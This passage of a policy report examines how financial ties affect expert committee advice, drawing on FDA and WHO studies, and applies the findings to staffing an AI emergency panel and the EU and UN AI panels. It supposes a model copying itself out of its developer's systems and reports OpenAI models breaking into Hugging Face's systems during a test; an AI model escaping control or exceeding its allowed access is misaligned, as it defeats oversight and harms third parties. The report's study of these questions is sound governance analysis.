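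A meeting report also differs from minutes because it does not attribute views to individuals, so readers could not tell if a member with a consultancy had argued strongly for a particular test or vaccine. The Review Committee accepted this confidentiality in 2011 but wanted more openness about appointments in return. WHO now names the participants but still does not explain how it decided that their interests were acceptable.

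## What research has found about financial ties and expert advice

WHO's unexplained decisions to clear experts matter more if financial ties change the advice experts give, and if WHO could find equally knowledgeable people without ties. Most of the research uses data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside advisers vote in public on new drugs. The research links some ties to more favourable advice, but has not shown that the money causes it. It also suggests that replacements without ties exist in many fields, though not all.

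### Newspaper statements in 2009

The study closest to the H1N1 controversy examined academics quoted in newspapers rather than committee members. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) covers 425 articles published in 12 UK national papers between 20 April and 5 July 2009, when the British government was deciding how much antiviral and vaccine to buy. The articles quoted 61 named academics. Two researchers classified the quotes, and others searched for the academics' ties to drug or biotechnology companies in the previous four years, finding them for 18 of the 61.

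The academics made 74 statements about risk that the researchers could compare with an official estimate. Academics with ties made 45 of them, and 35 of those (78%) put the risk higher than officials did, compared with 9 of the other 29 (31%). The researchers reported this gap as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of times something happens for each time it doesn't. Here they were 3.5 for academics with ties (35 to 10) and 0.45 for the rest (9 to 20), a ratio of nearly 8. After adjusting for academics who made several statements, the researchers put the ratio at 5.8. An odds ratio can make a gap sound larger than the percentages do, since 78% is only two and a half times 31%.

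Academics who promoted antivirals were also more likely to have financial ties. Seven of the 10 who promoted the drugs had ties, compared with 10 of the 47 who said nothing about them. For vaccines, the figures were five of nine and 13 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

Mandeville and colleagues called their work a scoping study. Their benchmark was the official estimate, which could have been too low. Journalists chose the quotes and may have preferred alarming ones. Influenza specialists probably did more work for companies than other academics and had more reason to worry about a new strain, but the comparison does not separate the two groups. It shows that newspaper readers saw higher estimates from people with ties, but it does not explain why those estimates were higher.

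### Votes on FDA committees

The FDA publishes transcripts of its committee meetings, which record votes and declared interests. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of its drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular product.

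The researchers compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, because a good drug should attract votes from both. They therefore had to leave out unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a relevant tie, which left at most 23 meetings. The FDA then commissioned the consultancy Eastern Research Group to extend the work. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added votes up to early 2008 and committees on medical devices and biological products.

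Both studies report a relative risk, which is the probability that someone with a tie votes for the product, divided by the probability for someone without one. For example, if half of those without ties vote yes, a relative risk of 1.10 means that 55% of those with ties do. The table shows the 95% confidence interval in brackets, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the range includes 1, there may be no difference between the two groups.

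| Company the voter had a tie to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the product (the sponsor) | 0.74 (0.39–1.39), 11 meetings | 0.85 (0.66–1.10), 39 meetings |
| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28), 18 meetings | 1.13 (0.98–1.29), 57 meetings |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17), 23 meetings | 1.07 (0.95–1.21), 71 meetings |

The competitor result is strange, because someone voting in a client's interest should oppose a rival's drug. FDA took it as evidence that advisers tend to vote against their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that advisers with ties to any company may generally favour industry. They also noted that their sponsor result came from very few meetings, and that FDA may have screened out people with sponsor ties more strictly.

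With more meetings, all three figures moved closer to 1, and none was statistically significant. But a separate simulation in the larger study found that people with competitor ties cast 95 yes votes, more than the expected 83 or so. Each study's result suited the organisation behind it. Lurie's employer, the consumer group Public Citizen, had threatened to sue FDA over disclosure, and FDA was defending its use of advisers with ties. However, Public Citizen shared its data with the consultants, who largely reproduced the original results.

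Both studies also recounted the votes without the people who had financial ties. None of the 76 outcomes changed in the first study, and seven of 139 changed in the second, but six of those seven changes created or broke a deadlock. The only outright reversal was on the influenza vaccine FluMist. In May 2007, a committee voted 9 to 6 that the vaccine's benefits exceeded its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Without the members who had financial ties, the committee would have voted the other way.

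Ties can matter more at a single meeting than these averages suggest. Lurie and colleagues cite a 2005 meeting, held after their study period, on the risks of three painkillers. Voters who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for voters without conflicts. Excluding the voters who had received fees would have led the committee to recommend taking two of the three drugs off the market.

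*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest of these studies, covering 1,379 members and 15,739 individual votes at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Unlike the two earlier studies, it separates members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote for its product than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If members with no ties were evenly split on a question, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance of voting yes. If these ties made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean an 83% chance of voting yes on the same question. Members with ties to both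 the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from members with no ties.

This last result is less reassuring for an Emergency Committee. When the FDA considers a drug, the maker's competitors often stand to lose from an approval, so someone who works for both the maker and a competitor has mixed incentives. But an emergency declaration can help all the vaccine manufacturers at once. When a member advises several of them, as Arnold Monto did in 2009, each tie adds to the incentive to favor a declaration.

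Weaker ties may matter less. In testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024), a former FDA official described a study of interests that fall short of a direct financial conflict but could look like one. The study found no association between these interests and votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014, though the official acknowledged that the study had limited power to detect an effect.

Evidence from other kinds of medical advice agrees with Pham-Kanter's. The review article *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* cites studies in which authors with financial conflicts were more likely to interpret data as supporting a treatment, and contributors to clinical guidelines with such conflicts were more likely to recommend it. All of this evidence is observational. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found only 12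 studies on guidelines and summarised them in words instead of calculating an overall effect.

### What a small bias does to a committee

A bias can be real and still seldom change a committee's decision. Suppose five of 15 members have financial ties, and each is 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes as a result. The expected number of yes votes rises by half a vote (5 × 0.1).

If the other members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting yes, the half vote raises the chance of a majority from 50% to about 60%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of a majority is more than 99% even without the half vote. A bias of this size therefore matters mainly when a committee is closely divided, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to ask about members' ties.

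The calculation doesn't apply to the Emergency Committee, which decides by consensus. The effect there could be smaller, because the 10 members without ties can challenge a weak argument before the committee agrees. It could also be larger if the members with ties are the leading specialists on the disease, because they may persuade the others and shift the whole committee's position rather than half a vote.

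FDA's voting procedure limits this kind of influence. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*, the agency decided in 2007 that members should vote simultaneously, for example by holding up cards. Members can still persuade each other during the discussion, but they can't wait to see how a senior colleague votes. In a consensus discussion, later speakers have already heard the earlier speakers' positions.

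To look for influence on the whole group, Lurie and colleagues tested whether committees with a larger share of conflicted voters were more favourable to the product. They found no relationship, although the sample was small. Their comparison of individual members cannot use unanimous votes, because everyone votes the same way. It therefore could not detect influence on the Emergency Committee's unanimous advice on Phase 6. A researcher would need records of the committee's confidential discussions to look for it.

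### Whether companies change experts' views or choose experts who agree

None of these studies can show whether a company's money changed an expert's view or the company hired someone who already held it. A manufacturer looking for an adviser on an antiviral will probably approach a virologist who thinks antivirals work. If she later votes for the drug, her vote looks the same in the data as the vote of a sceptic who changed his mind because of the fees.

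Pham-Kanter's advisory-board result is especially hard to interpret for this reason. Companies decide whom to invite onto their boards, and an expert who doubts a product has little reason to accept. The competitor result also fits selection of experts better than loyalty to a paying client, because people who generally like new drugs would both work with companies and vote for the products of those companies' rivals.

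Expertise also complicates the comparison, since someone who has run a company's trials may vote for a drug because he understands the data better than his colleagues do. The conference paper *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a statistical model to estimate each FDA adviser's skill separately from the bias associated with ties. But an adviser could have had that bias before forming the tie.

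Following the same experts over time would give better evidence. If a member voted more favourably after a consultancy began and less favourably after it ended, it would be more likely that the payments influenced her votes. If her votes were just as favourable before the first payment, it would be more likely that consultancies go to experts who already hold favourable views.

A member with an exclusive tie is more likely to favour the company, whether the money shaped their judgement or the company hired them because they already agreed with it. Leaving that person out therefore reduces the committee's expected bias. But the cause does affect which other safeguards work. Requiring experts to give up a consultancy before they join helps only if the money was shaping their judgement, because those who already agreed with the company would keep their views after the payments stopped. Experts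 with the same views whom no company has hired would also pass every financial check, so the committee would need to include sceptics as well.

### What disclosure has achieved

FDA tightened its disclosure rules in January 2002, and Lurie and colleagues compared meetings before and after. At meetings about specific products, FDA began reporting, in at least 94% of cases, the type of tie, its approximate value and whether it was to the sponsor or a competitor. The new rules had little effect on how many advisers had ties or had to step aside. Because the rules did not require FDA to name the competitor, the share of ties with a publicly named company fell from 54% to 1%.

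Disclosures also often fail to reach the people who need them. Only three of the 425 newspaper articles mentioned that a quoted academic had a potential conflict. Mandeville and colleagues wanted journalists to ask about interests and academics to volunteer them. They acknowledged, however, that a declaration may not show how large an interest is, and that readers may not know whether it influenced the expert.

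Disclosure could make advice worse. An expert who has declared a consultancy might feel free to argue more strongly for the client, and listeners might trust her more for being candid. The FDA studies do not test this. Lurie and colleagues measured the effect of the 2002 rules on what advisers disclosed, but not on how they voted.

Even FDA keeps some interests private. According to CSPI, it publishes the conflicts of members who receive a waiver, which is formal permission to take part, but not the weaker interests that could merely look like conflicts. Health policy researcher Kanter (2024) asked FDA to either publish those too or give the members concerned a nonvoting role. The nonvoting role resembles Barbara Mintzes's proposal for WHO.

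GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has also criticised FDA for not publishing how it decides whether guest speakers have conflicts and should take part. Advocacy groups are another possible channel for company money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives on its committees who are active in groups that drug companies fund.

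### Whether equally expert people without ties can be found

Governments and companies often want the same scientists, which *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls the "shared pool" dilemma. The FDA commissioned Eastern Research Group to investigate it. For *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored the expertise of 124 committee members from 0 to 1, based on their years of experience, publications and citations. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and the other 92 averaged 0.31. For an average member of the sample, that gap equals about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications.

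The score measures seniority and output, not knowledge of the product under review. Among advisers with waivers, the value of the financial interest had no clear relationship to the score. This suggests that the FDA could have excluded the people with the largest interests first without losing a disproportionate share of its most experienced advisers.

The researchers then tried to find replacements for 17 members who had waivers, from the four meetings in their sample with the most waivers. In about 88 hours, they identified 70 candidates, with an average score of 0.54. FDA searched the candidates' publications for conflicts and found that 32 had disclosed financial ties and five had indirect ones, such as company grants. Another 30 had stated that they had no conflicts, and there was no information on the remaining three. In principle, the 30 could fill every place except one of the two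 in pharmacology.

FDA tested the search on the 17 existing members, all of whom had needed waivers, and found that three had declared in print that they had no conflicts. If the search was equally unreliable for the candidates, about nine of the 30 would probably have needed waivers. That would leave roughly 21 people for 17 places, although the test group was too small for more than a rough estimate. The surplus was uneven, with 10 apparently unconflicted candidates for five places in clinical neurology and only one for two places in pharmacology.

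Ackerley and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the possibility of creating conflict-free panels was "speculative" and that the extra screening could delay decisions. *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (FDAnews, 2007) describes a letter in which several public interest groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. CSPI, one of the critics, claimed in its press release *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts* that replacements would be easy to find.

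The data support neither side fully. The consultants also wrote that any equally qualified group would have substantial conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with the 30 candidates who had declared none. But "easily" is also too strong, because nobody asked the candidates whether they were willing or available. The search also ignored geographic and gender balance, and WHO must consider geography when it forms an Emergency Committee. The 88 hours would be too long for a committee that has to meet the next day, but they would be little work for an organisation that keeps a list of experts ready.

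FDA's later experience is a better test of whether independent experts can be found than a search on paper. FDA explained that a law effective in October 2007 barred members with a financial interest that the committee's advice could affect, unless the committee needed their essential expertise, and capped the number of such waivers. *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, by Hayes et al., reports that declared conflicts on FDA's cancer drug committee have been rare since then. It also cites an analysis of 385 meetings, 27% of which included at least one voting member with a past financial tie. So whether FDA has found independent experts depends partly on how far back it looks for ties.

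Limiting conflicts of interest may also have slowed the FDA committees' work and lowered its quality. In a letter, the watchdog group POGO (2011) quoted Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, as saying that the agency had trouble recruiting qualified people and had delayed some meetings after finding conflicts. POGO argued that she was wrong, citing the FDA's own data on its committees.

FDA's recruiting methods also affected how many experts it found. In GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees*, staff and former members generally agreed that the agency and industry wanted the same leading experts. But FDA officials also considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit. GAO found that this produced a limited number of nominations and that wider outreach might have helped. People who recommend colleagues are likely to suggest others from their own circle, including those with the same industry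 contacts.

The difficulty also varied by field. In Lurie and colleagues' data, people with declared ties accounted for 10% of attendances by members and voting consultants on the reproductive health committee, but 51% on the committee for anaesthetics and life support drugs. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees.

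## Who has frontier AI expertise, and how existing AI panels handle their ties

An AI emergency panel could probably find enough independent experts, even though companies build almost all of the leading models. The panel would need to know about much more than building models, and universities still publish most AI research. In 2026 the European Commission filled a 60-member AI panel under rules that barred employees of AI companies. It would be harder to get the facts that only developers hold, and to handle the many ties experts have to AI companies other than employment.

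### Where the models and the researchers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92%), companies and universities built five together, and universities built one on their own. OpenAI released the most (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for reasons such as record performance or frequent citation, so the list doesn't include every model. But companies lead universities by so much that a different selection probably wouldn't reverse the result.

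The same report tracks where new AI PhD graduates from the United States and Canada go to work. In 2010, 76 went into industry and 72 into academia. In 2022, the figures were 280 and 79. In 2024, 288 went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government. Stanford HAI puts industry's share at 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024. The 2024 share is 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position.

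Industry's share fell because academia hired more people, while industry hired about as many as before. The earlier imbalance will still take a long time to even out, since about 1,860 of these graduates went to industry between 2015 and 2024 and 775 went to academia. These figures are a rough guide to frontier expertise, because "industry" includes banks as well as OpenAI, and the survey leaves out China, which produced 30 of the notable models in 2025.

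Universities, however, produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11% from companies. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This could mean that academics have become more influential, or that companies no longer publish their best work.

The second explanation is probably at least partly right. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the code used to train them. For several of the largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the amount of training data or the training time. A professor who is a leading AI researcher can therefore know little about how a company made its newest model.

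### What an emergency panel would need to know

Suppose a model has copied itself out of its developer's systems and is running on rented computers in several countries. A panel asked whether this is an international emergency would need at least five kinds of knowledge, and developers are strong in only some of them.

The first is the model's internals, meaning how the developer trained it, what safeguards it has and whether earlier versions behaved the same way. The developer's own engineers know most about this. Outside researchers can study models whose parameters anyone can download, so universities have people who understand how such systems work in general, but they lack information about this particular model.

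A panel could get that information from the company without giving one of its employees a seat. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the rules for the EU's AI panel, lets a member in charge of a task ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. But the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, can refuse the request. Outsiders may also not know what to ask for, whereas an engineer who had worked on the model would know which records exist.

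The panel would also need experts in incident forensics, who can work out from computer logs what the model did and in what order. The developer, the cloud companies and any victims would each hold part of the evidence. Independent evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, have some of this expertise. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the EU panel could not be effective without them. He feared that it would otherwise repeat the mistakes of earlier expert groups, which he thought had too many AI generalists far from the technical work. But evaluators may depend on developers for access to the models they test.

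Expertise in cyberattacks and biological weapons is easier to find outside the companies that develop AI. A microbiologist at a university or government laboratory can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, and doesn't need to know how the company trained it. Measuring how much the model adds to what a person could find elsewhere is harder, and takes experiments as well as knowledge of biology. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed such "human uplift studies" among the skills sought.

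Infrastructure is more concentrated. To judge whether anyone could shut the model down, the panel would need people who know the data centres, chips and networks it runs on. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. Google also trains frontier models, so a data centre engineer there may have the same conflict as a model developer. Electricity and telecoms regulators know some of these systems without working for the companies that run them.

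The panel would want emergency planners, economists and lawyers to assess the public consequences, such as hospitals losing their computer systems or people panicking. Few of them need to have worked for an AI developer.

So the claim that developers hold the frontier expertise is true of one kind of knowledge and partly true of two others. Governments are weak in the most technical areas. They hired only 2% of new AI PhD graduates in 2024, although they can also recruit experienced staff or people without a doctorate.

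### Ties other than a job

An expert who has never worked for an AI developer can still depend on one. Zenner wrote that the best people in AI often have links to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

Shares are a stronger incentive than most fees. If a developer pays an expert 8,000 dollars for advice, she keeps the money whatever the panel later decides. If she owns shares worth 1 million dollars and an emergency declaration cuts their price by 5%, she loses 50,000 dollars. Former employees may still hold shares, so leaving a company doesn't necessarily end their financial interest in it.

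Computing credits let a laboratory use a company's computers for free or at a discount. The credits may never appear as income in the laboratory's accounts, but an academic who could not otherwise run large experiments might find them harder to replace than a grant. Access to unreleased models creates a similar dependence. An evaluator who offended a developer could lose the access needed for their next study, even if the developer had never paid them.

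Working for a government with a stake in AI can also be a conflict of interest. When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia had nominated. According to the UN's report of the debate, Ukraine's representative said this person managed a leading state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. The accusation came from a country at war with Russia, and the report includes no reply from the expert. But a disclosure form that covered only AI companies would miss a tie of this kind.

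### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented dispute over an undisclosed AI tie involves Epoch AI, the group that compiles the list of notable models. Epoch also created FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard test, of very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. The first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned this support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

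More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays the post's claim that the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. Their non-disclosure agreements only required them to keep the problems secret. Epoch's own agreement prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier.

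The December announcement also left out that OpenAI, whose model was tested, had access to much of the benchmark. Meyer (2025) covered the criticism on 21 January in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained the agreement on data access and ownership when it announced the partnership.

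Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model itself on a separate set of problems, which it was still preparing, The Decoder reported. The secrecy damaged trust in work that may have been sound, as it did for the scientists who wrote WHO's 2004 influenza guidance.

The case also shows a weakness in declarations of interests. If one of the mathematicians had joined an AI panel in early December 2024 and been asked about work for OpenAI, they would honestly have answered no. Epoch's staff would have known about the tie but could not have disclosed it without breaking their agreement. An honour-based system like WHO's would therefore have missed it even if every expert had been honest. A panel would have to ask experts who funds their projects and whether any contract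 limits what they can disclose.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It now also publishes a list of donors, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which gives the date and amount of each grant and sometimes its purpose. Grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, total about $48 million since June 2022, including $600,000 for computing. With such funding, a research group can pay for computing without taking credits from a developer. But it may then depend heavily on one donor, and an expert from such a group should declare that too.

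### Which way a tie might push

In 2009 critics suspected that vaccine makers' money had pushed WHO's experts towards declaring an emergency. An expert with financial ties to an AI developer would often have the opposite incentive. If governments would respond to a declaration by making the company withdraw its model, an expert who owned its shares would have a reason to call the incident minor. This is an inference, and the studies of how financial ties relate to committee votes do not test it because they come from drug regulation.

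A rival's employee might gain from a finding against one company, since customers could switch to the rival's model. But if governments were likely to restrict every model of the same type, the rival would lose too and might prefer no declaration. The same expert's incentive could therefore depend on the panel's question. The puzzling results in the FDA studies for advisers with ties to competitors are another reason for caution.

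Other experts might lean towards calling an incident an emergency. Evaluators and security firms could get more work after one. Someone at a charity whose donors fear an AI catastrophe might find it awkward to say that a serious-looking incident was harmless. A government employee might protect a company from their own country or welcome a finding against a foreign one.

A panel could try to balance these incentives by including experts on several sides, but the incentives would cancel out only by luck. If the developer's engineer knew far more about the model than anyone else in the room, a critic with the opposite incentive could not correct every biased claim the engineer made.

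A bias against declaring an emergency might also be harder to detect than a bias toward declaring one. Investigators looked into WHO's 2009 declaration partly because governments had visibly spent money on vaccine. If a panel decided an AI incident was not an emergency and nothing bad followed for a year, few people would ask who had served on the panel.

### How the UN and EU panels chose their members

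Neither of the two official AI panels is an emergency committee. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence writes an annual report on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and can publish shorter briefs. The EU's scientific panel is closer to WHO's model because it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes. The panel can also start work on an alert without being asked, which WHO's Emergency Committee cannot do.

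The table compares both with WHO's current practice.

| | UN panel | EU panel | WHO Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints | The Commission, after an open call | The Director-General, from the IHR roster and other WHO panels |
| Who is excluded | The UN's public account names no disqualifying tie | Employees and contractors of AI providers | Anyone who refuses to declare interests; WHO judges other ties case by case |
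| What members declare | Financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | Jobs, advisory roles, research support and public positions from the past five years; current shares and patents; family interests | Interests from the past four years, including those of a spouse or children |
| What the public can see | Members' names and the panel's reports; the UN's public account does not mention publishing declarations | Names, CVs, full declarations, and advice without business secrets | Names and posts; summaries of interests for some committees |
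| Who was appointed | 40 members, some from the private sector | 60 members, mostly academics | 16 members and one adviser (mpox, 2024) |

The UN received over 2,600 applications for its Scientific Panel on AI from more than 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the members' terms as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. No country has more than two nationals on the panel.

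Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests, and the United Nations cites this as a safeguard of the panel's independence. But outsiders can't check disclosures they can't read, as WHO's critics found in 2010. Being able to check them matters more for this panel than it would for a panel of academics, because people from the private sector can join.

In March the members elected Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as co-chairs. Bengio also sits on the EU panel and has chaired the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of research on AI risks. Like WHO's Directors-General, the organisers of AI panels seem to turn to some of the same people repeatedly.

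The EU panel took longer to set up. The European Commission opened its call on 16 June 2025 and announced the members almost a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Nobody could run such a long selection after an emergency had begun. But qualified applicants who weren't chosen went onto a reserve list, so the Commission already has declarations from people it could appoint next.

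Nationality also affected the EU selection. The rules call for at least one expert from each member state, if a suitable one applies, and require four-fifths of the panel to come from the EU or closely associated countries. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert in the most advanced AI. All 27 member states are represented on the final list. Together with two members from Iceland and Norway, the EU members hold 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. The other 11 went to people from countries including the United States, Canada and China.

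The European Commission says that most members work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to one research centre at the University of Cambridge, where two more members used to work. Another three come from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that announced his appointment (CAIS 2026). The five members with links to the Cambridge centre may share assumptions that a form about company money would not reveal, even though those links are not a conflict of interest with industry.

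### What the EU rules catch

The EU's exclusion is stricter than anything in WHO's rules, but narrower than the Commission's first draft. *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, quotes the draft as saying that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in an AI provider. ICCL wanted any declared conflict to make an expert ineligible. It also pointed out that the draft contradicted itself, because it required members to have no conflicts of interest but also required the panel's organisers to consider possible conflicts when giving members tasks.

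The final regulation resolves the contradiction mostly in favour of flexibility. It bars employment and contracts, drops the wider ban on financial interests, and leaves the Commission to assess everything else. According to the application form, answering "yes" does not automatically disqualify a candidate. The next table applies the final rules to the ties discussed above.

| Tie | Treatment under the EU rules |
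|---|---|
| Current job or contract with an AI provider | Barred |
| Former job or consultancy | Declared if it was within the past five years |
| Shares | Declared if worth more than 10,000 euros in one company, or if they carry at least 5% of the votes |
| Grant to the expert or the expert's institution | Declared if it was within the past five years |
| Computing credits or free model access | No separate question, but research support includes "non-monetary support" |
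| Confidentiality agreement | No separate question, but the form asks about anything else that could undermine independence |
| Government job | Declared if the government body has an interest in the panel's field |

The ban on contracts may not cover research money paid through a university. If a professor's university signs a research agreement with a developer, she has no contract with the company herself, even if the money pays for her whole laboratory. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription, however, does have a contract with an AI provider. The regulation seems to deal with this by barring only relationships that could affect an expert's independence, which leaves the Commission to decide which relationships those are.

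If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. It must publish members' declarations, but the regulation's list of documents to publish does not include the Commission's reasons for accepting a member's interests, and WHO has the same gap. The Commission also asks search engines not to show the declarations in their results, so readers have to know where to look.

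Zenner thought industry ties would be acceptable if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. But ICCL said in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that avoiding all conflicts was the only way to keep industry influence out. Zenner's argument is reasonable for votes, because an alert needs a majority of the members (31 if all 60 seats are filled), so a few members with ties could seldom decide the result.

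It is weaker for the work that comes before a vote. The Commission can give each task to a lead member (rapporteur) and two contributors, and only they may see the developer's confidential information. The other 57 members would have to rely on what these three told them. A member's consultancy could matter much more in a group of three than in a panel of 60, so the Commission's check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a task is probably more important than its check when it appoints the panel.

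The panel has already discussed the kind of event an emergency committee would face. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. Members also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and how well people can monitor models. The Commission announced the meeting's subjects, but not who prepared the discussion or whether anyone had to stay out of it.

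## How an AI emergency panel could be staffed

An AI emergency panel could draw most of its members from outside the developers, but it would still need the developers' records. Published proposals don't settle how it should get both. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test. The incident is a useful case because OpenAI let outside researchers examine it before finishing its own investigation.

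### Proposals for an AI emergency

In 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for a global contingency plan, international bodies to prepare for emergencies, and agreed-upon "red lines" for AI. They did not say whether the bodies would be part of the UN, according to Futurism.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction have become too serious. If so, governments might set up a panel in the middle of a crisis, with as little time to check its experts as WHO had in April 2009. Chatham House also proposes ready-made protocols that governments or international institutions could activate once someone crossed a red line. A panel of experts could decide whether that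 had happened.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for responding to AI emergencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two people who led the work, now chairs the EU's scientific panel. The listed contributors include staff of the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but the writing group came from research institutes, a university and the conference itself.

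Other proposals concern the information and powers a panel would rely on. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that companies share information faster if reporting a serious incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* raises the question of who decides when an AI incident becomes an international emergency. It argues that governments should plan how to use their existing powers instead of inventing complex new institutions.

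The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* has the most specific staffing numbers, though they are for a science panel rather than an emergency panel. It recommends a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. The expert committee would be about as large as WHO's Emergency Committees. Keeping governments in a separate council could reduce political pressure on the experts, but the experts' ties to AI developers need separate rules.

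### Who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company used outside lawyers as well as its own staff, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist them. An internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the work. To study the models' behaviour, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

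METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice and spent six days there in total. They published their report on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its role.

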